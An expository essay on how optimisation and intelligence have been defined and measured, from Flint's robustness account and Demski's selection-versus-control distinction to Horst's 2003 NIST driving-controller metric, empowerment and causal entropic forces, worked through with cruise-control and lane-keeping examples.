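On a slope, the throttle's range limits how well the controller can hold its speed. Opening the throttle fully adds 70 km/h to the 100 km/h that the flat-road setting gives, so on a climb that slows the car by 80 km/h, it can reach at most 90 km/h. On a descent that adds 40 km/h, the car still travels at 110 km/h with the throttle closed, unless the controller can also brake.

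When a gust moves the car, the camera registers the movement. But when a lane marking fades away, the software loses the measurement it steers by, even though the car may still be perfectly centred. If it mistakes a seam of tar for the edge of the lane, it will follow the seam as precisely as it followed the paint. Flint observes that systems with a separate controller can be robust to changes in the thing they control but brittle to changes in the controller. For example, a self-driving car may cope with being somewhere else in the city, but not with changes to critical bits in its computer's memory.

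Neither cruise control nor lane keeping treats a stopped lorry ahead as a disturbance. The car is still travelling at the set speed of 100 km/h in the middle of its lane, so both systems stay inside their target sets until the collision. Adaptive cruise control adds a distance sensor and a target gap, but manufacturers' manuals commonly warn that it may not react to a stationary vehicle. One reason is that radar software tends to discard echoes from stationary objects, because most come from signs and bridges.

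### How small is small, and does a valley count?

Flint requires the target set to be small but doesn't say how small. On the hill above, throttle positions from 0 to 100 per cent give steady speeds from 40 to 140 km/h. Speeds within 1 km/h of the set speed make up a fiftieth of that range, so reaching them takes 5.6 bits if every throttle position is equally likely. For the same controller, a tolerance of 10 km/h lowers the figure to 2.3 bits.

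The analyst can choose the basin just as freely. Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions would make a bottle cap an optimiser, since it confines the water to a small part of the room. Flint replied that the water was inside to begin with, and that a molecule placed outside would not tend to go back. One critic then imagined a cap that lets molecules in but never out. Whether this bottle qualifies depends on whether the analyst counts vapour in the room among the possible starting states, although the bottle behaves the same either way. Another reader noted that adding dummy variables that always reset to zero can make the basin as large as one likes without changing the target set.

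A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* objected that the clause about disturbances was redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin after a disturbance will by definition still reach the target. Without the clause, the definition describes what mathematicians call an attractor, as Flint more or less acknowledges. The reviewer is right about the mathematics, but for a car on a real road, nobody knows in advance where the basin ends, and one finds out by disturbing the system.

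Attractors are very common. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on its slopes, and a metal bar that is hot at one end settles to an even temperature. Flint accepts that the ball and valley form an optimising system, though a weak one. The ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but not if a barrier blocks its way. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. *Defining optimization*, a discussion of difficult cases by agent foundations researchers, also accepts that attractors are optimisers but treats agents as the more interesting class.

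The reviewer thought this conceded too much. If learning doesn't matter, then bacteria optimise for infection and runaway global warming optimises for heat, yet these dangers need very different remedies from dangerous AI. The reviewer defines agency as optimisation plus learning, so an agent must be able to steer many possible worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Cruise control has no advance information about the hills it will meet, and its running sum of errors is arguably a one-number memory of what the road requires, but it learns nothing that would help on the next hill. A controller that re-estimated the car's weight after someone attached a trailer would come closer to being an agent.

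The electronics in a cruise control system can't hold any speed without a sensor, an engine and fuel, so it's hard to single them out as the optimiser. Flint compares looking for the optimiser inside a system to asking whether the fuel pump is the true source of a car's motion, and would ask only whether the whole system optimises. That is reasonable as a definition, but it's not much help to a crash investigator, who has to find out whether the lane markings, the camera, the software or the driver failed.

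Some of Kennaway's readers argued that the intelligence was the designer's, since the designer's reasoning produced the controller's rules. Kennaway agreed that the designer had reasoned, but held that the finished device works only by what the designer put into it. A person can understand a thermostat completely without knowing how anyone came up with it.

### Drawing the line

The easiest response to Kennaway is to accept that a thermostat has a very small amount of intelligence, as Albus did with his scale from thermostats to Einstein. Flint's continuum of robustness fits this view, but robustness doesn't put all systems in one order. One controller is clearly more robust than another if it withstands every disturbance the other does and at least one more. A tree, however, can grow back from a stump, which Flint thought in 2020 no machine could match, but it can't hold a car at 100 km/h.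 To rank the tree against cruise control, somebody has to decide how much each kind of disturbance counts.

Another response is to require something inside the system, such as a model of the world or a search through options. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) separates two processes that people call optimisation. Selection generates many candidates, evaluates them and outputs one, as a program does when it compares a thousand routes on a map. A controller has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, gets partial feedback as it flies and can't take back a turn.

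The distinction affects how one measures optimisation. When a system selects a route from a list, an analyst can score the choice fairly objectively by comparing it with a random route from the same list. Nobody observes the paths a controller didn't take, so choosing a baseline for it requires judgement. The distinction also affects which mistakes are acceptable. A learning program can crash a simulated car a million times if the final version drives well, but every decision made on a public road has real consequences.

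Evan Hubinger and colleagues had recently defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition excludes thermostats as well as bottle caps, and Demski thought it excluded too much. He described a range of systems that starts with the bottle cap, which has no sensors, and goes on to thermostats and plants. Guided missiles come next, because they may track a target with a simple model but probably calculate their course from formulas. Chess programs, which do search, are at the far end. He thought systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess programs.

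Kennaway argued that neither a thermostat nor a cruise control contains a model. Critics replied that a thermostat's sensor reading carries information about the room, which makes it a sort of model. He answered that a thermometer has the same information but controls nothing. The thermostat works because of its rule for switching the heating on and off, and that rule doesn't represent anything.

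Many self-driving cars have a search inside the controller, which Demski considered the best known way to build a powerful controller. The planning software compares possible paths in a model of the road, and the car then follows one of them. This is how such a car can get round the stopped lorry, which lane keeping can't do. But the search depends on the model, so if the perception software has missed the lorry, the planner may choose a smooth and efficient path straight through it. Search also isn't always necessary for a good result, since a formula can sometimes give the best throttle setting directly. If a controller had to search to count as intelligent, a car that searched and a car that used a formula would be classed differently even if they drove identically.

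A third group of writers treats goals as part of an observer's description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals, in the sense that matters, if one can reliably predict it by assuming that it does. A thermostat minimally meets this test, but its goal is so abstract that one could connect the same device to a water tank or a car's throttle. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, similarly held that a system seeks a goal if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanism.

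The answer therefore depends on who is asking. A driver who wants to know how fast the car will be going in ten minutes does best to think of the cruise control as aiming at 100 km/h. A mechanic fixing a stuck throttle needs to know about the wiring. Both descriptions are correct, and no further fact settles whether the controller really has a goal. But people can extend the goal description too far. For example, a driver who thinks of lane keeping as "trying to drive safely" will expect it to respond to the lorry. Goal descriptions work well inside the basin, but a safety assessor is mostly interested in its edge, where the behaviour has to be explained by the mechanism.

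The last proposal, from an essay posted in 2026, defines intelligence as the degree to which a system uses information and feedback to direct energy and other resources into work that serves a goal. The system also has to maintain itself or its goals, and keep or widen its future options as conditions change. A wildfire releases far more energy than a mathematician, but it doesn't use information to direct that energy. A thermostat does, but it controls only temperature, and the essay rates it as perhaps a thousandth intelligent. Plants rank higher because they adjust many things at once.

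This separates cruise control from the ball in the valley, whereas Flint's definition distinguishes them only by degree. The ball has no sensor, and its path to the bottom doesn't depend on information about where the bottom is. Cruise control measures the car's speed and adjusts the fuel sent to the engine in response. The emphasis on energy seems less useful for driving, because the steering motor in a lane-keeping system uses very little energy, yet a small movement at the wrong moment can kill someone. The definition also has no unit, so it doesn't determine whether a car that eases off before the top of a hill to save fuel is more intelligent than one that holds its speed exactly.

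### Two cars with the same score

An assessor deciding whether to approve a lane-keeping system would learn more from which disturbances it can handle than from any of these proposals, none of which would settle the question. Suppose a red car and a blue car, both with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, drive the same test route and meet 1,000 disturbances: 900 gusts, 90 stretches of faded marking and 10 stopped vehicles. Both cars cope with every gust and score 99 per cent overall. The red car also copes with every faded stretch but would have hit all 10 stopped vehicles if the test driver hadn't braked. The blue car copes with the stopped vehicles but drifts out of its lane on 10 of the faded stretches.

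The score also depends on the route. On a road with 900 gusts, 50 faded stretches and 50 stopped vehicles, the red car would drop to 95 per cent, while the blue car would rise to about 99.4 if it drifted as often per faded stretch as before. An assessor can predict these scores from the results for each kind of disturbance, but not from the overall figure of 99 per cent alone.

For each disturbance, the assessor can also record how large it was when the system failed, such as a side wind of 70 km/h or a 40-metre gap in the paint. An engineer needs these limits to define an operational design domain. The assessor can then record what happened after the failure, because a system that warns the driver as soon as it loses the lane marking is much safer than one that carries on along a seam of tar.

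A list of this kind covers only the disturbances that somebody thought of. It may also miss combinations, since a car that copes with gusts and with faded paint separately may fail when a gust hits on a bend with faded paint. Twenty kinds of disturbance make 190 pairs. To estimate risk, the assessor also needs to know how often each disturbance occurs on real roads and how much harm a failure does, because drifting onto an empty hard shoulder is not as bad as driving into the back of a lorry.

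Withstanding more disturbances isn't always better. In Kennaway's puzzle, the cruise control keeps the car at 100 km/h even when the driver brakes, which counts as robustness under Flint's definition. An assessor therefore has to mark some disturbances on the list, such as the driver braking or steering, as ones the system must yield to.

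## An intelligence score for a self-driving controller, NIST 2003

A list of the conditions that a controller handles correctly can also be turned into a single score. John Horst, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tried this in *Exercising a Native Intelligence Metric on an Autonomous On-Road Driving System*, a paper for a September 2003 workshop. He scored two versions of one part of a driving controller at 41.96 and 69.64 bits of intelligence. Horst thought most researchers treated such systems as black boxes and measured only the systems' behavior. He wanted a score "native" to the system, which an engineer could calculate from the design.

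### From the journey down to the manoeuvre

Horst's controller uses NIST's real-time control system (RCS) architecture. RCS divides driving into layers, and each layer turns a command from the layer above into smaller commands for the layer below. On a trip to a shop and a hospital, the journey manager decides the order of the stops, so the car goes to the shop first if the shop closes at six. The destination manager plans the roads to the hospital, much as an online map does. The route segment manager takes the car from one intersection to the next and chooses its lanes. The driving behaviour manager handles situations such as overtaking and school buses, and the manoeuvre manager deals with objects in the car's own lane. Controllers below these calculate the exact path and operate the steering, brakes, transmission and throttle.

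Each layer is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. For example, the manoeuvre manager may have an order to follow the lane, with two slow objects ahead that the car can go round but can't straddle. Its world model contains facts such as each object's width, height, type and speed, and a set of rules determines from these which manoeuvres are safe. The plan for this case compares the speeds of the two objects and checks whether there is room to pass. If there isn't, the car slows down. Otherwise it steers round one object and then the other.

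Because the controller was layered, Horst could score one layer without the others. He scored only the manoeuvre manager's response to a single object that was stationary or moving more slowly than the car. His group was still writing the state machines for the whole controller and checking them in simulation.

### Rolling a die for every obstacle

The Native Intelligence Metric, which Horst (2002), in *A Native Intelligence Metric for Artificial Systems*, had introduced a year earlier, counts only correct behaviour. The assessor writes down which behaviour is correct, using sources that don't depend on the controller, such as drivers' manuals and the judgement of good drivers. Without that rule, designers could call correct whatever their controller happened to do. The assessor then sets aside every part of the design that doesn't produce correct behaviour, and calculates how probable the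 rest would be by chance:

score = −log₂ P(D* | H),

where D* is the part of the design that behaves correctly and H is a hypothesis about how chance would have produced it.

This has the same form as optimisation power, which Yudkowsky proposed five years later, except that Horst classes each manoeuvre as correct or incorrect instead of ranking the outcomes. His full definition also includes the difficulty of working out the correct behaviour from the rules of the road, but he gives no figure for it, so the published scores don't include it.

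Horst expected a completely random baseline to give an extremely small probability, so he imagined a driver who rolls a die whenever there is a slower object in the lane. The roll determines whether the driver goes round the object on the left, goes round it on the right, drives over it, straddles it, slows down to follow it, or stops on the shoulder. An earlier list in the paper has "make contact with the object" in place of stopping, which doesn't affect the arithmetic. The die-rolling driver can already see the object and carry out all six manoeuvres, so the score covers only the choice among them.

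Horst defines a road condition by which of the six manoeuvres are acceptable. At least one is always acceptable, so there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible combinations. If a tall crate blocks a narrow lane that has no shoulder, slowing down may be the only acceptable choice. A roll of the die would select it one time in six, so a correct response is worth log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits. A correct response is worth 1 bit when three manoeuvres are acceptable and 0 bits when all six are. Horst multiplies the probabilities for the separate conditions, which is equivalent to adding their bits.

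He compares two controllers. The six-manoeuvre controller can tell one type of object from another, so it can drive over a paper bag when that is right. The five-manoeuvre controller can't tell a bag from a rock, so it never drives over anything. When several manoeuvres are acceptable, each controller picks at random among those it can do.

| Acceptable manoeuvres | Bits per condition | Conditions counted for the six-manoeuvre controller | Conditions counted for the five-manoeuvre controller |
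|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.585 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.585 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.263 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 63 conditions, 69.64 bits | 31 conditions, 41.96 bits |

### Where the gap comes from

The five-manoeuvre controller scores so much lower because Horst leaves out all 32 conditions in which driving over the object is acceptable, even when the controller does something else that is also acceptable. If there is a paper bag in the lane and the car may either drive over it or slow down, the controller correctly slows down but gets no credit for it.

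If the controller gets credit for such choices, it fails in just one condition, where driving over the object is the only acceptable manoeuvre. Its score is then 69.64 − 2.585, or about 67.05 bits, and the gap shrinks from 27.7 bits to 2.6. The counting rule accounted for about nine tenths of the difference. By Horst's count, the die-rolling driver is 214 million times less likely to match the six-manoeuvre controller than the five-manoeuvre one, compared with six times less likely after the recount.

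Horst partly conceded this, writing that the size of the difference might seem unjustified and that perhaps he should not have excluded all those conditions. The recount also fits his own principle better, since the assessor is supposed to discard only what fails to match correct driving. Horst cannot keep both the 41.96 bits and his main claim, which is that the conditions a system recognises, its design and its successful performance are all equivalent. One could defend the exclusion by saying that the controller slows down behind the bag without recognising that it could have driven over it, but then the five-manoeuvre controller would recognise 31 conditions and act correctly in 62.

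The six-manoeuvre controller acts correctly wherever the other one does and in one more condition, so ranking the two doesn't require a score in bits. A score would be more useful for comparing controllers with different weaknesses, such as one that never drives over anything and one that never slows down behind an object. Most passengers would have a strong preference between those two, but they get the same score, 41.96 bits by Horst's rule and 67.05 by the other rule, because the arithmetic is the same whichever manoeuvre is missing.

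### A paper bag and a child

When a child is standing in a wide street, the car may pass on either side, slow down or stop on the shoulder, but it must not drive over or straddle the child. Four of the six manoeuvres are acceptable, so choosing one of them scores only 0.585 bits. If a paper bag is in the lane, with a lorry close behind and traffic on both sides, the only acceptable choice is to drive over the bag. That choice scores 2.585 bits, more than four times the score for responding correctly to the child.

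A controller that made a mistake only in the child's condition would score 69.05 bits, 2 bits more than one whose only mistake was to brake for the bag. The score depends on how hard it is to choose correctly by luck, not on how much harm the wrong choice would do.

Horst also counts each condition once, however often it occurs on real roads. Someone who wanted to estimate risk would add up something different:

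expected harm = Σ (frequency of the condition × probability of a wrong manoeuvre × harm if it is wrong).

Suppose a car faces the bag condition 50 times a year and the child condition twice, and that braking hard for a bag does 1 unit of harm on average, while hitting a child does 10,000. The controller that always fails with the bag causes 50 units of harm a year, and the one that always fails with the child causes 20,000.

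Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, describes the usual ways of combining results from many problems. One is to average them, weighting each problem by its probability. Horst's total is in effect 63 times such an average, with all the conditions equally likely. Another is to take the worst result on any problem, which guards against systems that do well on many easy problems and badly on the hard ones. But with Horst's scoring, the worst result would be zero for both the controller that hits the child and the one that brakes for the bag. Hernández-Orallo also warns that a problem scored from 0 to 10,000 will dominate one scored from 0 to 1, though he adds that this isn't necessarily wrong if both use the same unit, such as euros. An estimate of harm relies on this difference in scale, because hitting the child should count for far more than braking for the bag.

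Weighting the conditions would fix the ranking, but the result would be an ordinary risk assessment, no longer the logarithm of a probability. Trying to add utilities to optimisation power led back to expected utility in a similar way.

Horst's assumption of independence causes a different problem. Multiplying the probabilities is right for the die-rolling driver, who rolls afresh for each condition, but a controller's correct choices may all come from the same rule. If a controller receives credit for every correct choice, one with the single instruction "slow down behind any object" is correct in 32 of the 63 conditions and gets 27.7 bits. A controller that drove over everything in its path would get the same score. One fault can also affect many conditions. If a camera makes objects look lower than they are, then in any condition where straddling seems acceptable, the car may try to straddle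 objects it can't clear.

The total also depends on how finely the assessor divides the conditions. Counting day and night separately would make 126 conditions and raise the six-manoeuvre controller's score to 139.3 bits, without any change to the controller. Horst expected designers to aim for the highest score they could get, a practice he called "design for analysis", and dividing the conditions more finely would be an easy way to raise the score.

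### Scoring a design without driving it

Horst wrote, "Intelligence can potentially be measured without system realization!" He hoped such a score would save engineers time and reduce danger, as simulation does.

His argument comes from the theory of finite state machines. If a machine ends each run in either an "accept" or a "reject" state, one can describe it by the input sequences it accepts. Horst held that engineers can convert any of the controller's state machines into this form. The inputs are the facts in the world model, such as an object's height and speed. If every accept state leads to successful driving, the accepted inputs are the situations the car can handle, and an engineer can list them from the design alone.

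An engineer who went through the combinations before anyone built the car might find one for which the controller had no plan. The same analysis would show which facts the sensors have to provide.

But Horst says that humans must verify that the accept states lead to successful driving, so his metric will depend on performance tests rather than replace them. He hoped to avoid testing the complete system once its parts had passed their own tests. That works only if the parts don't interfere when they run together. Horst claimed the equivalence for each state machine on its own and left the case of several running at once, as they would in a car, for later work.

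The equivalence also starts from the world model rather than the road, so the car will still drive over a rock that its perception software mistakes for a paper bag. A correct decision can also come too late. At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during a half-second delay. Horst listed timing as an open problem. In a lecture at NIST's *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) Workshop* (2012), Edward Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that timing is often part of what makes a program correct, although the definitions of widely used programming languages leave it out.

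Hernández-Orallo calls this kind of assessment white-box evaluation. It is powerful when both the program and its tasks have exact definitions, as in draughts, which Jonathan Schaeffer solved. It becomes difficult or impossible as programs grow more complex and include random elements, so researchers test behaviour instead. Horst's state machines were unusually easy to inspect because an engineer could read their table of 63 conditions, whereas a neural network that turns camera images into a path for the car has no such table.

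### The argument Horst borrowed

Horst defined native intelligence as "specified complexity", a term from a disputed argument about the origin of life. He cites *The Design Inference* (1998) by William Dembski as the source of his method. Dembski is a mathematician and philosopher who became a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things come from an intelligent cause and not from evolution.

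Dembski started from the fact that improbable things happen all the time. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is extremely improbable, but nobody suspects a trick unless it also matches some independent pattern, such as all heads. Dembski argued that when something is improbable enough and matches an independent pattern, we can rule out chance and infer design. Shallit (2002), reviewing a later book of Dembski's, pointed out that specified complexity is neither of the two standard measures of information. Shannon's is based on the probabilities of messages, and Kolmogorov's is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Horst thought his score was roughly like Shannon's measure, since it too is minus the logarithm of a probability, and wanted to explore the similarity.

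The philosophers Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design*, objected to the method of ruling out chance. They thought one should instead compare how probable rival hypotheses make the observation. Dembski replied that his patterns generalised the ordinary statistical practice of deciding in advance which results would count against a hypothesis. The philosophers' objection applies to the controller that slows down behind everything. Its 27.7 bits are strong evidence against a die, but its behaviour is what one would expect from a single line of code, and an assessor who compared it only with the die would not discover this.

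Most of the dispute, however, is about inferring an unknown designer, and nobody doubted that engineers had designed Horst's controller. Dembski (2023), in *Measuring the Degree of Intelligence in Design*, says that improbability alone is enough for measuring an agent already known to be intelligent. In his example, his neighbour's dog can open doors with lever handles, Dembski can also open sliding doors and doors with knobs, and a locksmith can open still more. The fewer doors each of them fails to open, the higher their score.

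This would give Horst's two controllers quite different scores. The five-manoeuvre controller fails in one of the 63 conditions, so if they were all equally likely, it would score log₂ 63, or about 6 bits. The six-manoeuvre controller never fails, so its score would be infinite. If the calculation used the conditions' real frequencies, the score would measure reliability, and a controller that failed in one encounter out of 1,000 would get about 10 bits. The score still wouldn't distinguish a failure involving a bag from one involving a child.

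### From measuring intelligence to testing robots

Horst's work was part of Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems, a series of workshops that NIST started in 2000. Meystel, Albus, Messina and colleagues (2000) set out the first workshop's goals in *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*. They asked how a buyer could choose between rival intelligent systems. They wanted one set of measurements for performance and another for intelligence, which they described as a potential ability to solve a task in good time. A machine's performance may not match its intelligence, because success also depends on luck and on the machine's body.

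The separation was hard to maintain because they used Albus's definition of intelligence, which is based on success. They accepted that measuring intelligence often means measuring success. One contributor, L. Fogel, thought there could be no absolute metric, because the same achievement may be worth a great deal to one person and little to another. A year later, Messina, Meystel and Reeker (2001) were still asking whether measuring the performance of intelligent systems differed from measuring that of any other system. NIST asked for quantitative engineering approaches to measuring intelligence in its announcement of the *2002 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'02) Workshop*, and Horst's metric was one response.

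The workshops later concentrated on performance. In *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) 2006 Workshop*, Madhavan and Messina reported a focus on practical problems in industry, security and the military. A recurring subject was NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness, which runs from basic principles to proven use. NIST was also developing standard tests for robots that search collapsed buildings, and a guide to which robots suited which situations. The theme of the eleventh workshop, in 2012, was performance measurement for networked physical systems such as robots and smart electricity grids. NIST included a session in memory of Albus and Meystel.

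This change makes sense for machines with a single job. Hernández-Orallo recommends testing specialised systems on their tasks and reserving tests of ability for general systems, which must handle problems they haven't seen before. A driving controller is specialised, and its buyer mainly needs to know where it fails.

The US Army Research Laboratory was collecting that kind of information at about the time Horst was working on his metric. Madhavan and Messina describe how it tested an unmanned ground vehicle in 2002 and 2003 on 646 missions, covering about 560 kilometres of rolling vegetated, rolling arid and urban terrain. The testers varied the starting points, directions and distances at random. They recorded whether the vehicle finished each mission, how far and for how long it drove itself, and the possible causes when a mission ended early.

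## Simulated agents that keep their options open

In every case so far, somebody outside the system has decided what counts as success, whether that was reaching the airport, holding a set speed or choosing one of Horst's acceptable manoeuvres. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by measuring how much of the future a system could influence, or how many different futures are open to it, regardless of which would be good. If this worked, an engineer could make a car behave sensibly without first writing down a goal for it.

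### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can influence the states it will later observe. The mathematics comes from Claude Shannon, who worked out in the 1940s how much information a noisy communication line can carry. In empowerment, the world is the line, the agent's actions are the input, and its later sensor readings are the output.

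*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the definition for a sequence of n actions. For an agent that starts in state s, it amounts to

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′),

where A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the sensor reading after the last of them, and I is the mutual information between the two. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the actions. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. Without it, a driver who always brakes would score zero, since her actions never vary, even though she could have steered.

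If chance plays no part, the agent's actions determine the result, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

A car in the middle lane of a quiet motorway can keep its lane, brake, move left or move right. These four outcomes give it an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If lorries draw level on both sides, it can only keep its lane or brake, which leaves 1 bit. If a third lorry is so close behind that the car can't brake either, it can only keep its lane, and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

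These figures don't count steering into one of the lorries. Strictly speaking, crashes on the left and right are two more outcomes, which would bring the boxed-in car back to 2 bits. Looking further ahead mostly solves this problem, because a wreck stays where it is while a moving car can reach more and more places. If ordinary driving could take the car to 30 different places within ten seconds, the two wrecks would raise its score only from 4.9 bits to 5.

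Chance lowers empowerment even when the number of outcomes stays the same. Suppose a driver on ice can steer left or right, but the car goes the wrong way one time in ten. She can still reach both sides, but she has about 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. If the car went the wrong way half the time, she would have none.

An agent's control also depends on whether it takes its situation into account. Suppose a car is steered by a lever with two positions, one for left and one for right, and their effects are swapped on half of all days. A driver who ignores which kind of day it is has 0 bits of control, because either position turns the car left half the time. A driver who takes the day into account has 1 bit. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* distinguishes these two versions of the measure and calls the second "context-dependent".

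The number of sequences grows quickly with their length. With four actions at each step, there are 16 sequences of two actions and more than a million sequences of ten. Many of them end in the same state, but a program has to calculate which ones do. For example, moving left and then right brings the car back to its original lane. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the exact quantity as notoriously demanding to compute. Researchers usually approximate it, sometimes with neural networks.

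### Which differences count

Someone still has to decide which differences between states count, even though no one has to name a goal. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor", a matrix that picks out the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. If the motorway car's sensor registers only the lane, braking and keeping the lane produce the same reading, and the score drops from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

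The choice of what to include in the state can also raise the score. If the state includes a radio with eight stations, the car gains 3 bits wherever it is. The boxed-in car with a radio then has 4 bits, twice the 2 bits of a car on the open road without a radio.

Influence also counts only if the agent can observe it. The introduction *Empowerment* (2013) compares the measure to a combination of controllability (what one can influence) and observability (what one can perceive), two ideas from control theory. This requirement leaves a serious gap for safety. If a taxi forces a cyclist off the road and none of its sensors register the fall, the fall doesn't affect the taxi's empowerment.

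The precision of the sensors matters too. Position is continuous, so a car with perfect sensors and perfect steering would have infinitely many outcomes to choose from. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to the readings, which keeps the result finite. For the simplest case of this kind, Shannon's formula is

½ log₂(1 + variance the agent can cause / variance of the noise).

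If steering can vary the car's position with a standard deviation of 1 metre and the sensor has an error of 0.5 metres, this gives 1.2 bits. Reducing the error to 0.1 metres raises this to 3.3 bits, although the car can do nothing new.

So empowerment measures power rather than intelligence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of an agent's body and surroundings, and warns that it isn't meant to score a particular controller. An expert driver and a learner have the same empowerment in the same car on the same road. Likewise, a language-model agent (a program that carries out plans written by a language model) would have about 10 bits of empowerment if it were allowed to send any one of 1,000 prepared messages and could later check which one it had sent, but this figure wouldn't measure how many tasks it could complete.

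### Empowerment as a motive

An agent can use empowerment to choose its actions, although empowerment doesn't measure how well an agent chooses. The agent predicts the state that each available action would lead to, calculates how much empowerment it would have there, and takes the action that leads to the most.

Suppose the car between the two lorries works this way. It stays boxed in with 1 bit if it keeps its lane, but has 2 bits again if it brakes and drops behind the lorries, so it brakes. Most driving instructors would advise the same, and the car does it without being given a rule that driving between lorries is dangerous.

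According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Klyubin and his colleagues wanted to give agents a motive of their own that could lead to more complex behaviour. Their idea was that many natural drives help an organism survive by keeping it in control of its surroundings. The paper also cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment.

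A taxi that acted only to keep its options open would serve passengers badly. It would have no reason to drive into a passenger's cul-de-sac, because it would have more options at the junction outside. On the way to the airport, it might choose side streets with a turning every hundred metres over a motorway with one exit, even if the passenger missed the flight as a result.

A related proposal is to reward agents for using their options as well as having them. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), agents choose partly at random, to spread themselves over as many future paths of actions and states as possible. A car that chose this way would wander between the lanes of an empty motorway. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has three possible next states. If the future looks the same from all three, the agent has no reason to favour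 any of them, but if many more actions are available in the third, it gives more weight to the action that can lead there.

### Causal entropic forces

*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposed a more ambitious version from physics, which connects intelligence to entropy. Entropy measures how many arrangements are open to a physical system and how evenly the system spreads over them. Physicists already knew of entropic forces. A stretched rubber band, for example, pulls back largely because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is slack. The paper applied this idea to whole paths into the future instead of arrangements at one moment.

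Their calculation starts from the present state of the system and considers every path it might take over a period τ (tau), the time horizon. The causal path entropy is

S_c = −k_B Σ P(path | present state) ln P(path | present state),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which puts the result in physical units. (The paper has an integral, because the paths are continuous.) The entropy is high if the system might follow many different paths with similar probabilities. The causal entropic force then pushes the system in whichever direction raises this entropy fastest:

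F = T_c × the gradient of S_c,

where T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets how strong the push is.

One branch of a fork in the road might lead to eight equally likely routes within the horizon, and the other to two. The path entropies are then 3 bits and 1 bit, so the force pushes the car towards the first branch. The force disappears if the horizon is zero, if nothing in the system or its surroundings is random, or if the system would behave the same wherever it was.

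Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four simple systems:

- A particle in a two-dimensional box moved to the centre, the point furthest from the walls.
- A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it upright, although the force acted only on the cart. An upright pole can fall either way, so more of its possible movements are within easy reach.
- A large disc couldn't fit into a tube that held a small disc. It knocked another small disc into the tube, which freed the one inside.
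- Two discs in separate compartments lined up and pushed down together on the two handles of a string, which pulled a third disc to where they could both reach it.

They modelled the last two on tests of tool use and cooperation in animals such as chimpanzees, crows and elephants, and believed that no simple physical process had passed such tests before. They suggested that living things might estimate the force by using a model learned from experience to imagine a sample of possible futures.

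Causal path entropy includes variety that the agent doesn't control, which empowerment excludes, though the two are very similar and a commenter in the forum discussion *link causal entropic forces* called them essentially identical. If a patch of ice sends a car to one of eight places at random, whatever the driver does, the ice offers 3 bits of path entropy and no empowerment. An agent that maximised only path entropy might therefore steer towards the ice.

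### The objections to the 2013 paper

In *Comment*, the physicist Hilbert Kappen (2013) argued that the force should be zero in the simplest simulations. When each step depends only on the current state, the entropy of a path is the sum of what each step adds. That amount depends on the size of the random noise, which was the same everywhere in these simulations. Similarly, if a person tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right, each toss adds one bit. Ten tosses add ten bits wherever the walk begins, so no starting point is better than another.

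Kappen argued that the walls don't create a force. They would if they absorbed the particle, but in the paper it bounces off them, which only turns each path into its mirror image. He allowed that his argument could fail if the calculation left out part of the system, and that this might explain the tool and cooperation results, but Wissner-Gross and Freer hadn't mentioned any such requirement. If Kappen is right, their formula doesn't explain why the particle moved to the centre or how the cart raised the pole.

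He also considered a continuous-time version. Path entropy then grows without limit as the steps get shorter, so one has to measure it relative to a baseline, some other way the system might have moved. The paper doesn't specify this baseline, which would be much like the one optimisation power needs.

In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, another physicist, Enrique Canessa (2013), wrote that he had published the main relations a decade earlier using a simpler model. He also wrote that it was "only partially true" that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths.

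In the best-known criticism, published in the *New Yorker*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that the physics was made up, since real particles don't look ahead. The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, replied that physicists often learn by asking what would happen under an invented law. In an earlier post, Ball (2013) had himself noted that the researchers "just imposed" the force on the particles.

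But Ball came to agree that a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, went too far. According to the video, the software could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so". Ball wondered whether it had made any money or had just performed reasonably well in a simple simulation of a stock market.

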